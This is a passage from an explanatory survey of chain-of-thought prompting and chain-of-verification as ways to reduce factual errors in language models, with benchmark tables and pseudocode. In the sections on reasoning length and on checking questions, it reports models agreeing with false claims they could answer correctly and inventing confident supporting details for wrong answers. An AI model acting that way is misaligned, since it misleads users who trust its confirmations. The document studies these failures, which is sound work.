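With chain-of-thought, both models improved on misleading edits and on claims spread online, where "No" is the most common right answer, but got worse on changed facts and on health and science, where "Yes" is the most common. The same pattern would appear if the models had only become less willing to say "Yes". On health and science, F1 rose for both models while accuracy fell, which also suggests a change in how often they gave each answer. Chain-of-thought may still have helped them recall some facts, but these figures aren't enough to distinguish better recall from a change in how often the models say "Yes".

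Hu and colleagues also read 100 of the few-shot chains. The reasoning and the answer were both correct in 38 and both wrong in 51. Another 4 had a right answer but flawed reasoning, and 6 had sound reasoning but a wrong answer. Their standard for correct reasoning was fairly generous. One chain they cite as correct gives the yuan's official exchange rate against the dollar on a certain day as 6.5675, while their own evidence gives 6.5782. The question was only whether the rate had moved by 27 basis points, so the false figure did not make the answer wrong.

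Accuracy also depended on how many facts a question required. Even with few-shot chain-of-thought, ChatGPT's F1 on the Wikipedia questions fell from 51.3% when one fact was enough to 45.2% when more than three were needed.

### More examples, voting and revision

Hu and colleagues compared other versions of chain-of-thought on a sample of 1,400 questions, 200 from each task. They do not name the model in their results.

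| Prompt | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CoT with 3 examples | 43.3% | 43.9% |
| CoT with 12 examples | 44.7% | 44.8% |
| CoT with 3 longer, more complex examples | 40.0% | 39.7% |
| Self-consistency | 45.1% | 45.0% |
| Self-refinement | 46.0% | 46.2% |

Self-consistency samples several chains for the same question and takes the most common answer. Self-refinement uses a second prompt to get feedback on the first answer, which the model then revises. Both use several times as much computation as a single chain. With 1,400 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the two methods' leads of 1.8 and 2.7 points over ordinary chain-of-thought are only suggestive.

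The complex examples lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model could not generalize from a few long, multi-stage explanations. The subject also differed, since all three examples concerned claims by American politicians and commentators.

The content of the examples may matter less than one would think. In the 12-example prompt, as the paper prints it, two questions come with reasoning about unrelated topics. For instance, a question about a film's ratings comes with an explanation of how the co-founders of Nike met. That prompt still scored higher than all the prompts with fewer examples.

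### Counting false statements in longer answers

*The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced HaluEval 2.0, a benchmark that measures factual errors in everything a model writes in a free-form answer. It can therefore detect false statements around a right answer, which a benchmark with three possible answers cannot. Its 8,770 questions cover biomedicine, finance, science, education and an open domain of general knowledge.

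GPT-4 first extracts the factual statements from a response and then judges each one true, false or unknown. Only false statements count as errors. The micro hallucination rate (MiHR) is the average share of false statements per response:

MiHR = (1/*n*) × Σ (false statements in response *i*) / (all statements in response *i*)

where *n* is the number of responses. The macro hallucination rate (MaHR) is the share of responses with at least one false statement. If one response makes ten statements, one of them false, and another makes two true statements, the MiHR is 5% and the MaHR is 50%. Longer answers tend to raise the macro rate even when each statement is just as reliable.

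On the full benchmark, ChatGPT made far fewer errors than either Vicuna model. Each cell gives the macro rate followed by the micro rate.

| Domain | ChatGPT | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 14.7% / 3.6% | 50.6% / 17.6% | 52.5% / 18.8% |
| Finance | 25.3% / 6.3% | 46.2% / 13.2% | 50.8% / 14.7% |
| Science | 18.3% / 4.2% | 34.4% / 8.8% | 40.1% / 10.4% |
| Education | 33.1% / 8.4% | 55.8% / 17.9% | 58.4% / 19.1% |
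| Open domain | 47.2% / 13.2% | 65.4% / 29.2% | 66.8% / 29.2% |

Li, Chen and colleagues kept only questions to which ChatGPT had given three dissimilar answers, a sign that it might be making them up. That selection should have put ChatGPT at a disadvantage, which makes its lead more convincing. However, GPT-4's judgements were checked against human ones only on ChatGPT's responses, where they agreed 91.5 to 94.7% of the time, so GPT-4's accuracy in judging Vicuna's responses is unconfirmed. The gap is also much wider than on Pinocchio, where few-shot prompts brought Vicuna-13B level with ChatGPT in accuracy. Apparently the models differ in reliability when they write freely, and a test that has them choose from three options doesn't reveal this.

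Li, Chen and colleagues tested chain-of-thought on a harder subset of 1,000 questions with ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat 7B, a model from the generation after Vicuna's. They did not test Vicuna. ChatGPT's micro rates were as follows.

| Domain | Plain prompt | Zero-shot CoT | Few-shot, no CoT | Few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 14.0% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 13.9% |
| Finance | 13.6% | 12.4% | 12.1% | 11.9% |
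| Science | 6.4% | 6.3% | 7.1% | 5.1% |
| Education | 17.2% | 16.0% | 19.2% | 25.2% |
| Open domain | 17.9% | 17.2% | 21.9% | 20.7% |
| Average of the five | 13.8% | 13.1% | 15.0% | 15.4% |

The paper concludes that chain-of-thought can significantly reduce errors in larger models such as ChatGPT, but the figures give this only modest support. Zero-shot chain-of-thought lowered the micro rate in all five domains, but by at most 1.2 points. Few-shot chain-of-thought lowered it in four domains relative to examples without reasoning, but the average rose because the rate in education went up by 6 points.

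For Llama 2-Chat 7B, "Let's think step by step" raised the micro rate in four of the five domains and the average from 25.2% to 27.1%. The macro rate rose by 8 to 9 points in biomedicine, finance and education and fell by 8 points in the open domain. With about 200 questions per domain, a macro rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points. The prompt seems to have harmed the smaller model across the domains taken together, but the ranking of individual domains is not very reliable.

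Supplying documents had a far larger effect because it gave the models information that the plain prompt lacked and a chain of thought could not supply. When Li, Chen and colleagues added two snippets from a web search to the prompt, the macro rate in biomedicine fell from 48.8% to 24.0% for ChatGPT and from 71.4% to 43.2% for Vicuna-13B.

They also tested a procedure they call self-reflexion, in which the model answers, looks for errors, and writes a corrected version if it finds any, for up to five rounds. They ran it only on Llama 2-Chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The largest model made fewer errors afterwards, with a clear improvement in the open domain and slight ones in finance and science. The two smaller models could make more errors, because they replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Asking a weak model to criticise itself can therefore increase its errors,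 so self-refinement's good result on Pinocchio may not hold for Vicuna.

### Why the same model gains on one dataset and loses on another

In *Chain-of-Knowledge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that corrects each reasoning step with retrieved information. They compared it on ChatGPT with several baselines, including standard few-shot prompting and few-shot chain-of-thought.

| Dataset | Standard, 3 examples | CoT, 3 examples | Standard, 6 examples | CoT, 6 examples |
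|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims), accuracy | 51.8% | 57.8% | 53.4% | 55.6% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts), exact match | 22.7% | 29.9% | 24.0% | 34.4% |
| FeTaQA (questions on tables), BLEU | 20.7 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.4 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams), accuracy | 61.6% | 59.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% |
| MMLU Physics, accuracy | 44.3% | 41.9% | 44.7% | 43.5% |
| MMLU Biology, accuracy | 80.6% | 81.5% | 81.1% | 81.7% |

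Chain-of-thought did worse than standard prompting on FeTaQA, MedMCQA and MMLU Physics, but the three results are not equally good evidence that it harms factual accuracy. On MedMCQA, it lost 2 points with three examples but gained 2 points with six. FeTaQA asks for free-form answers and was scored with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. A correct answer in different words can have a low BLEU score, so the drop may reflect a change of style. Accuracy fell with both prompts only on MMLU Physics, by 2.4 and 1.2 points.

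Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the losses to false statements in the reasoning. They used an automatic fact-checker to compare ChatGPT's reasoning on HotpotQA with Wikipedia, and it rated only 54.3% of first steps and 52.1% of second steps as accurate. However, chain-of-thought helped most on HotpotQA, by 7 to 10 points, so frequent false steps cannot by themselves explain the losses on other datasets. The effect of chain-of-thought probably depends on how often direct answering fails. HotpotQA questions usually require two facts, and ChatGPT answered fewer than a quarter of them exactly right when it did not write down the first fact.

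Pinocchio's Wikipedia questions come from FEVER, the dataset used in the three-example test above, so the two results can be roughly compared. Few-shot chain-of-thought raised ChatGPT's score by 1.5 points on the Pinocchio questions and by 6.0 points in the three-example test. The model and the underlying claims are much the same, but the examples differ, and so does the wording, because Hu and colleagues turned the claims into questions. A gain of a few points on one set of prompts may therefore shrink considerably on another.

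*ERBench* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows a further risk with yes-or-no questions. It generates questions from databases and asks each one in two versions, one correctly answered "Yes" and a negated one correctly answered "No". A typical question that needs two facts is whether the director of a certain film was born in the 1950s. The tests used only films that the model identified as familiar.

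| Model | "Yes" questions, direct | "Yes" questions, CoT | "No" questions, direct | "No" questions, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 36% | 0% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 59% | 80% | 40% | 66% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 79% | 100% | 6% |

With chain-of-thought, GPT-4 was the only one of the three models that clearly became better at answering the questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy halved on questions whose correct answer was "Yes" and rose very sharply on those whose correct answer was "No", so a test with only one kind of question would have been misleading. Averaged over both kinds, its accuracy rose from 37% to 45%. Llama 2 went from nearly always answering "No" to nearly always answering "Yes", and its average accuracy fell from 51% to about 43%.

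Oh and colleagues also checked whether the explanations contained the facts needed for the answer. When asked directly about films, GPT-3.5 gave 92% of the needed facts even on the negated questions, where its answers were never right. It could produce the relevant facts but did not base its answers on them. On "Yes" questions about footballers, chain-of-thought raised the share of needed facts in the explanations from 9% to 67%, but accuracy fell from 81% to 59%. Many of the right answers without chain-of-thought must have been lucky guesses, and including more of the needed facts still did not reliably lead to correct answers.

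### Gains concentrate in calculation

Individual results like these depend heavily on the dataset, so a survey of many is more useful. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, reviewed 4,642 papers from three conferences held in 2024 and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answering, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain from chain-of-thought was 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Average performance across these three categories rose from 45.5 to 56.9 with chain-of-thought, but across all the other categories it rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

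Sprague and colleagues do not count the difference of 0.7 as a success, since chain-of-thought also uses more computation. Direct answers might have improved as much with the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets. The gains from chain-of-thought reached 41.6 and 66.9 points on two sets of mathematics problems, but there was little or no difference on commonsense questions. They also divided the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects from history to physics, by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the total improvement on MMLU.

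Suppose a fifth of the questions in an exam involve calculation, and chain-of-thought adds 15 points on those but only 0.2 points on the rest. The overall gain is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 3.2 points, and about 95% of it comes from the calculation questions. Seeing only the total could mislead someone into concluding that chain-of-thought had improved the model's recall of history and law.

The likely reason is that writing out a calculation lets a model keep track of the intermediate results it needs, while recalling who directed a film involves no step-by-step procedure. When Sprague and colleagues had models write a plan for solving a problem, most of the benefit came from carrying the plan out step by step, and much less came from having the plan. An ordinary program such as a Python interpreter usually carried out the plan better than the model did.

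Chain-of-thought still produced a statistically significant gain in 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset, across 13 datasets of knowledge, commonsense and everyday reasoning. Nearly half of these gains were on MMLU and a harder version of it. StrategyQA, whose questions each require several facts, improved for 10 of the 14 models, although Kojima and colleagues had found no real benefit on it in 2022. MuSiQue, which also requires combining facts, showed no overall gain, so chain-of-thought does not always help on such questions. Outside mathematics, Sprague and colleagues found no feature of a question that predicted whether chain-of-thought would help.

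ChatGPT's loss on MMLU Physics does not fit this pattern well, since physics questions often involve equations. But the loss was small and came from one model on one subject, so the broad survey is better evidence. The survey is less useful here because it contains little closed-book recall. The comparisons it classes as encyclopedic knowledge usually came from tests that supply documents, and most of its own datasets ask for multiple-choice or short answers.

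### Reasoning models and factual recall

By 2024, prompts with and without chain-of-thought had become harder to compare. Sprague and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out their reasoning by default when given a suitable problem. To get direct answers, they had to instruct models to answer immediately and then check that the answer came early in the output. Reasoning models produce a long chain before every answer, so adding "Let's think step by step" compares one chain of thought with another, much as Pinocchio's zero-shot prompts did. It is more informative to compare reasoning switched on and off, where the model allows it, or shorter and longer reasoning.

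Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) made the second comparison in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They tested 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on three sets of closed-book questions: SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric (which reflects what people want to know) and FRAMES (which requires combining several facts). They varied the amount of reasoning through a model's effort setting or a limit on reasoning tokens. For models with neither option, they appended the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. They told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

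Longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most models. o4-mini generated more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three sets. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and the open model gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort and nothing further at high effort. The two Gemini models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as their reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, then levelled off. Zhao and colleagues attribute this gain to the lowest limits, which often cut the reasoning short.

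Factual errors often increased as models reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. It fell for two models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Almost all of these changes came from models abstaining more or less often. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had declined at low effort. For Grok-3 mini, 93.1% of the errors that disappeared became abstentions, and the rest became correct answers. Suppose a model declines 40 out of 100 questions, and with longer reasoning it attempts 20 of those and gets 2 right. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would show a 2-point improvement, even though the model makes 18 more errors.

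The reasoning text suggests how a model comes to answer a question it might otherwise decline. When gpt-oss-20b was asked in what year a researcher had received a certain honour, at low effort it considered some possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort it proposed "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, said it was "fairly sure" and gave the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and the early commitment to an answer resembles the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues found in ChatGPT.

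Their statistical evidence for it is weaker. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's eventual wrong answer first appeared 17.2% of the way through its reasoning at high effort, compared with 45.7% at low effort. But this percentage would fall even if the model made its guess at the same point and then kept writing. For example, a guess made after 200 tokens is two thirds of the way through a 300-token chain but a tenth of the way through a 2,000-token chain.

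Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little from longer reasoning. They consider arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. Let A be the right answer, W the trained model and Y everything the model writes. The model produces Y from W and the question alone, so for a given question

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; W)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. However long the model reasons, its text cannot carry more information about the birthday than its weights already do.

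The inequality sets an upper limit, and a model that answers immediately may be well below it. The limit is therefore consistent with the gains that Calderon and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues found when models reasoned before answering. Zhao and colleagues accept that switching reasoning on can help, but say that the benefit of additional reasoning levels off.

The two sets of results are consistent if a fairly short chain is enough for a model to recall most of the facts it can, and further reasoning mainly affects whether it answers or abstains. Abstention also depends on the model's training and the prompt. When told to answer only if sure, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of the questions, so Zhao and colleagues had to drop the instruction for those two models. Newer models may abstain at different rates, which a test can detect if it reports abstentions alongside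 right and wrong answers.

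## Chain-of-verification: drafting, questioning and revising

In chain-of-verification, the same model writes the draft, checks it and revises it. This works only if the model answers a narrow question about a fact more reliably than it states the same fact in a long answer.

### The four steps

Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the method with a request that ChatGPT handled badly: to name some politicians born in New York City.

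The model first drafts an answer from an ordinary prompt. Llama 65B, the main test model, was not trained to follow instructions, so the researchers put three example requests with answers before the real request. A chat model needs only the request. In the illustration, the draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.

The planning prompt again begins with three worked examples, followed by the request and the draft. Each example shows a draft and lists the facts in it, with a question to check each one. The model follows this pattern to write questions such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" and the same for Trump and Bloomberg. It chooses the wording itself, without a fixed template.

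The model then answers the questions. In the version that answers them one at a time, the prompt contains three unrelated questions with answers, followed by the question to be checked. The model now says that Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens, New York City, and Bloomberg in Boston. All three answers are right, and two contradict the draft.

The revision prompt contains the draft, all the checking questions and their answers. The model writes a new list that keeps Trump and leaves out Clinton and Bloomberg. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who was born in New York, now comes second.

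Asking for the whole list again would probably not have achieved this. When Dhuliawala and colleagues reworded the request, ChatGPT gave a slightly different list that still included Clinton and Bloomberg. A likely reason is that the two tasks require recall in opposite directions. To write the list, a model must start with a city and recall people born there, and Clinton and Bloomberg are easy to recall because she represented New York in the Senate and he was the city's mayor. A checking question names the person and asks for the birthplace, which the training text probably states directly.

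For biographies, the long drafts and their examples took up too much of the prompt, so the researchers split each draft into sentences and ran the planning and revision steps on one sentence at a time.

Newer models can follow chain-of-verification without worked examples. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) adapts the method to mathematics using instructions alone. The model solves a problem, writes two to four questions that each check a specific step or calculation, answers them separately and then gives a final solution.

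### Four variants

The variants differ mainly in what the model can see while it answers a checking question.

| Variant | In view while answering a question | Calls for *n* questions |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The request, the draft, and the earlier questions and answers | 3 |
| Two-step | All the questions and the earlier answers, but no draft | 4 |
| Factored | That question alone | *n* + 3 |
| Factor+revise | That question alone; a later call compares the answer with the draft | 2*n* + 3 |

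The joint variant uses the least compute, but the draft stays in the model's context throughout. The two-step variant answers the questions in a separate call whose prompt includes the questions but not the draft. The model still writes all the answers in one text, so a mistake in an early answer can influence a later one.

The factored variant removes that influence too by answering each question in a separate prompt. It can also handle more questions, because they don't all have to fit into one prompt.

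Factor+revise checks for contradictions before the model rewrites the draft, whereas the variants above leave the model to notice them while rewriting. For each question, a separate prompt gives the model the original fact, the question and the new answer, and the model labels the fact "CONSISTENT", "PARTIALLY CONSISTENT" or "INCONSISTENT". It then repeats a consistent fact in full, repeats only the part of a partially consistent fact that agrees with the new answer, and leaves out an inconsistent fact. The revised answer uses the repeated facts and parts of facts.

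Revision after the comparison step can remove too much, as the paper's own illustration shows. The model is asked for the primary cause of the Mexican–American War. Its draft gives the war's dates and says that the war followed the US annexation of Texas in 1845, and that Mexico still considered Texas its territory despite the region's secession in the "1835 Texas Revolution". Asked when Texas seceded, the model answers 1836. This date conflicts with the draft, and the revised answer omits the whole clause about Mexico's claim.

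Both dates are defensible, since the revolution began in 1835 and Texas declared independence in 1836. The omitted clause also came closer to explaining the war than anything else in the draft. The label "PARTIALLY CONSISTENT" is meant for such cases, but it only helps if the model outputs it.

### The procedure as code

The factored variant takes a few lines of code. Here `model` stands for one call to the language model, and each set of examples is the fixed text at the start of a prompt.

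```
draft   = model(draft_examples + request)
checks  = split(model(plan_examples + request + draft))
answers = [model(answer_examples + q) for q in checks]
final   = model(revise_examples + draft
                + "From another source," + pairs(checks, answers))
```

The third line hides the draft from the model, because its prompts include only `q` from the earlier steps. The function `split` turns the model's list into separate questions. The worked examples teach the model to separate the questions with commas, so a question that contains a comma could break in two. Asking for one question per line avoids this.

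A draft with ten checking questions takes 13 calls, or 23 with the comparison. The answering calls can run at the same time because they don't depend on each other, and so can the comparisons. The user therefore waits for four rounds of calls, or five with the comparison, however many questions there are.

Sentence-by-sentence processing takes more model calls. In the version of the paper published in 2024, Dhuliawala and colleagues put factor+revise at 1 + *s* + 2*f* calls for a draft with *s* sentences and *f* facts. That covers one call for the draft, one planning call per sentence, and an answer call and a comparison call for each fact, with no final call because a program can join the surviving facts. A biography with 10 sentences and 20 facts would take 51 calls. By the formulas in the same paper, a version of SelfCheckGPT that compares each sentence with four other sampled texts would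 take 45.

### Why the draft has to be out of sight

If the draft says that Hillary Clinton was born in New York, a model that answers "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" with the draft in its context may repeat the claim instead of checking it. Dhuliawala and colleagues designed the two-step and factored variants to prevent this, and both did better than joint verification on every task they were tested on.

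Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a visible answer more directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked for a final choice with the first answer either still in the conversation or replaced by "xx". Most of the second prompts also contained advice attributed to another model. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first one was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When it got no advice and could see its first answer, it never changed it.

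Copying alone doesn't explain this. In a simpler task, choosing which of two numbers is even, the researchers replaced the visible answer with a wrong one, and Gemma abandoned it 74.5% of the time, so it was evidently still processing the question. Seeing an answer seems to raise the model's confidence in it, which matters most when the model is unsure, as it often is with obscure facts. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also changed their answers less often when they could see them. These percentages measure how often a model changes its answer, but they don't show how often the change is an improvement.

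The advantage of checking in a new session is less clear in a test on a more recent model. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a new session, with the finished piece but not the conversation that produced it, scored an F1 of 28.6%. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, but a single review there scored 27.1%, which is not significantly lower than the new session's score. The test is only indirect evidence about chain-of-verification, because Song's reviewer could see the text it was checking, whereas a factored checking call cannot.

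### "From another source"

The revision prompt must include the draft again so that the model can correct it. The prompt gives the draft under the heading "Context", then the words "From another source", then the checking questions and answers, although the same model produced both texts. In the worked examples, the revised passage keeps what the draft and the answers agree on. The comparison prompts in factor+revise also use the phrase "From another source".

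Dhuliawala and colleagues don't report a test of the phrase by itself, but later work suggests why it might help. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible first answer came from a different model, seeing that answer no longer made Gemma less likely to switch. It switched 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. The comparison is imperfect because that experiment relabelled the first answer, while chain-of-verification relabels the checks, but in both cases the model no longer sees a single answer presented as its own.

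In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical mistakes, mostly in arithmetic and mathematics, in either a user's message or the model's own reply. Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, which is the relative drop in how often they reached the right answer when the mistake appeared to be their own. A model with this blind spot that recovered from 60 of 100 user mistakes would recover from only about 21 of them in its own reply. When running chain-of-verification on a chat model, this is a reason to paste the draft into a new message instead of continuing the conversation in which the model wrote it.

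Relabelling has limits, however. The mistakes in that test were planted. When Tsui presented models' own naturally occurring errors to them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8%. Some of the errors they missed may have come from missing knowledge, which relabelling cannot supply.

### Open questions and the pull towards agreement

A checking question can ask for a fact or ask the model to confirm one. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that ChatGPT often handled the same fact differently depending on which form the question took.

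When asked for the birth date of Fumio Kishida, the former Japanese prime minister, ChatGPT correctly gave July 29, 1957, but when asked whether he was born on July 27, 1957, it said yes. It also correctly gave John F. Kennedy Jr.'s birthplace as Washington, D.C. However, when asked whether he was born in Boston, it answered "Yes" and repeated the claim, then said in the next sentence that he was born at a hospital in Washington. A program that read only the first word would have recorded the false birthplace as confirmed.

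A yes/no question also partly defeats the purpose of hiding the draft, because it repeats the draft's claim. "Was Fumio Kishida born on July 27, 1957?" includes the date from the draft, while "When was Fumio Kishida born?" leaves it out. In a test on lists, open questions gave slightly more precise answers than yes/no questions when the model answered each question separately.

Open questions can also presuppose a claim. Suppose a draft wrongly states that a physicist won a Nobel Prize in 1998. The question "In what year did she win the Nobel Prize?" presupposes that she won, and a model may supply a year. Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured the strength of this kind of pressure. Google's PaLM 2 consistently named the right capital for 190 of 193 countries when asked openly, but it went along with more than 70% of the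 false claims when asked to explain why some other city was the capital or to write an article saying so. Asking which major prizes the physicist won would be a safer check.

A model that agrees with a false claim may still encode the correct fact. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied twelve open models and found a small set of internal components that carry a signal that a statement is wrong. The signal appears both when a model judges a claim on its own and when a user presses it to agree. Disabling these components in one small model raised its rate of agreeing with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its factual accuracy barely changed.

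Some newer models, however, tend to answer "no" rather than agree. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and two Llama models, questions about legal texts. In English, turning a choice between two labels into a yes/no question increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203%. Four of the five models also favoured "no" when asked whether they disagreed, which suggests a preference for the word itself.

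Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models logic questions about words such as "probably" and "might", with reasoning turned off or down where possible. Most leaned towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question, and which one depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 leaned moderately towards "no" and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly towards "yes", while some small models answered "yes" almost every time. Only nine of the 29 beat chance both on questions where "yes" was right and on those where "no" was right.

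Neither test involved recalling facts, but together they give a broader reason to use open questions. A model biased towards "yes" will confirm the draft's errors, and one biased towards "no" will reject its true statements. An open question avoids both problems because it contains no claim to accept or reject.

Its disadvantage is that the answer alone doesn't show whether the draft is correct. The model still has to compare "July 29, 1957" with the draft, which sometimes takes further knowledge. If it had given Trump's birthplace only as "Queens", it would have needed to know that Queens is part of New York City to revise the draft correctly.

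### When the check is wrong

Chain-of-verification assumes that a model is more accurate, on average, when it answers narrow questions than when it drafts a full response. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' test with lists of people, about 17% of the names in Llama's drafts were right, while it answered about 70% of the narrow questions correctly. Individual checks can still fail, and the consequences vary.

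| Claim in the draft | Answer to the checking question | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| True | The same | The claim stays |
| False | The true fact | The model corrects or removes the error |
| False | The same false claim | The error stays and looks verified |
| False | A different false claim | The model removes the error or swaps it for another |
| True | A false claim | The model removes the true fact or replaces it with an error |

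Suppose the model had wrongly learned that Bloomberg was born in New York. It would list him in the draft, answer "New York" when asked for his birthplace and keep him in the final list. Hiding the draft would not help, because the error is in the model's weights, which produce both answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns of such false confirmations, especially in specialised fields such as engineering, where a model's knowledge may be limited or out of date.

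Larger models don't necessarily make fewer of these errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separates errors that vary when a model answers a question repeatedly from those that stay the same. As models grew, the varying errors became much rarer, but the stable ones remained as frequent or increased. Stable errors often differed between models, so having a second model answer the checking questions could expose some of them. A search engine could also help, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest one as an extension.

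Suppose the model correctly lists Trump but answers the checking question with "Florida". The revised list would probably leave him out. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that models give too much weight to such contradictions. They told Gemma how accurate its supposed adviser was, so they could calculate how much its confidence should change. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice had close to the right effect. When the answer was visible, as the draft is during revision, opposing advice still had twice the proper effect.

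The two failures can be combined in a simple model. Let *p* be the share of the draft's claims that are true, *k* the share of true claims that the checks confirm, and *m* the share of false claims that they confirm. If the model deletes everything the checks don't confirm, the share of true claims in the revised answer is

*p* × *k* / (*p* × *k* + (1 − *p*) × *m*)

This is higher than *p* exactly when *k* is greater than *m*. For example, if a draft has 70 true claims and 30 false ones, and the checks confirm 63 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones, the revised answer is 86% true but omits 7 true claims. If the checks repeat more of the draft's errors and confirm 25 of the 30 false claims, the revised answer is only 72% true and omits the same 7 true claims. If the checks repeat few of the errors but often give wrong answers about true claims, confirming 35 of the 70 true claims and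 10 of the 30 false ones, the revised answer is 78% true but omits half of the draft's true claims.

Replacing claims is riskier than deleting them. If the model always adopts the new answer, the revised text is as accurate as the checks, and the draft determines only which facts that text covers. Checks that are right 65% of the time would lower this draft's accuracy from 70% to 65%.

A more cautious response to a contradiction is to give no answer. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains a model to draft an answer, write and answer a checking question, and then answer the original question again. The model gives a final answer if its first and second answers support each other, and abstains if they conflict. It therefore doesn't have to choose between the draft and the check, but it still loses a correct draft answer whenever a faulty check leads to a wrong second answer.

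## What chain-of-verification achieves and where self-checking fails

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested chain-of-verification on two sets of list questions, a set of short questions with several answers each, and biographies. It improved the main score on all four. On the lists and biographies, the model improved mostly by deleting false statements, but it deleted some true ones too. Later tests on reasoning problems gave mixed results, and other researchers doubt that a model can correct its reasoning without outside help.

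### Lists of people and things

For the first test, the researchers used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to generate 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" Each question has about 600 correct answers in the database, but Llama 65B usually named only three or four people, so they reported precision and ignored recall. For the second test, they turned 55 Wikipedia categories, with only about eight members each, into requests to name some examples, such as endemic orchids of Vietnam or Mexican animated horror films.

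| Llama 65B prompt | Wikidata precision | Right / wrong names per question | Category precision | Right / wrong names per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 0.17 | 0.59 / 2.95 | 0.12 | 0.55 / 4.05 |
| CoVe, joint | 0.29 | 0.41 / 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.30 / 1.69 |
| CoVe, two-step | 0.36 | 0.38 / 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.52 |
| CoVe, factored | 0.32 | 0.38 / 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.52 / 1.52 |

Two-step verification did best on the Wikidata questions, where it more than doubled precision. Multiplying the averages by 56 gives about 33 right and 165 wrong names from the ordinary few-shot prompt, against 21 right and 38 wrong from two-step verification. The lists therefore lost 127 wrong names and 12 right ones. That is a good trade for a reader who will rely on the list as it stands, but a worse one for somebody who plans to look up every name anyway, because more than a third of the right names are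 gone.

The test was also small. The final lists contained only 59 names, so a precision of 0.36 has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 0.17, but the ranking of the variants is much less certain because two-step and factored verification differ by only about six wrong names.

On the category lists, factored verification raised precision from 0.12 to 0.22 and lost almost no right answers, while joint verification lost nearly half of them. The table gives two-step verification a precision of 0.21, but its counts of 0.50 right and 0.52 wrong names per question imply 0.49. The factored row has a smaller discrepancy, with counts that imply 0.25 instead of 0.22. These numbers are the same in the 2023 and 2024 versions of the paper. The two-step count of wrong names is more likely to be the misprint than the precision, because the paper calls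 factored verification the best variant on this task, which would be false if two-step verification had reached 0.49. A count of about 1.88 would fit the stated precision.

### Why accurate checks left most of the names wrong

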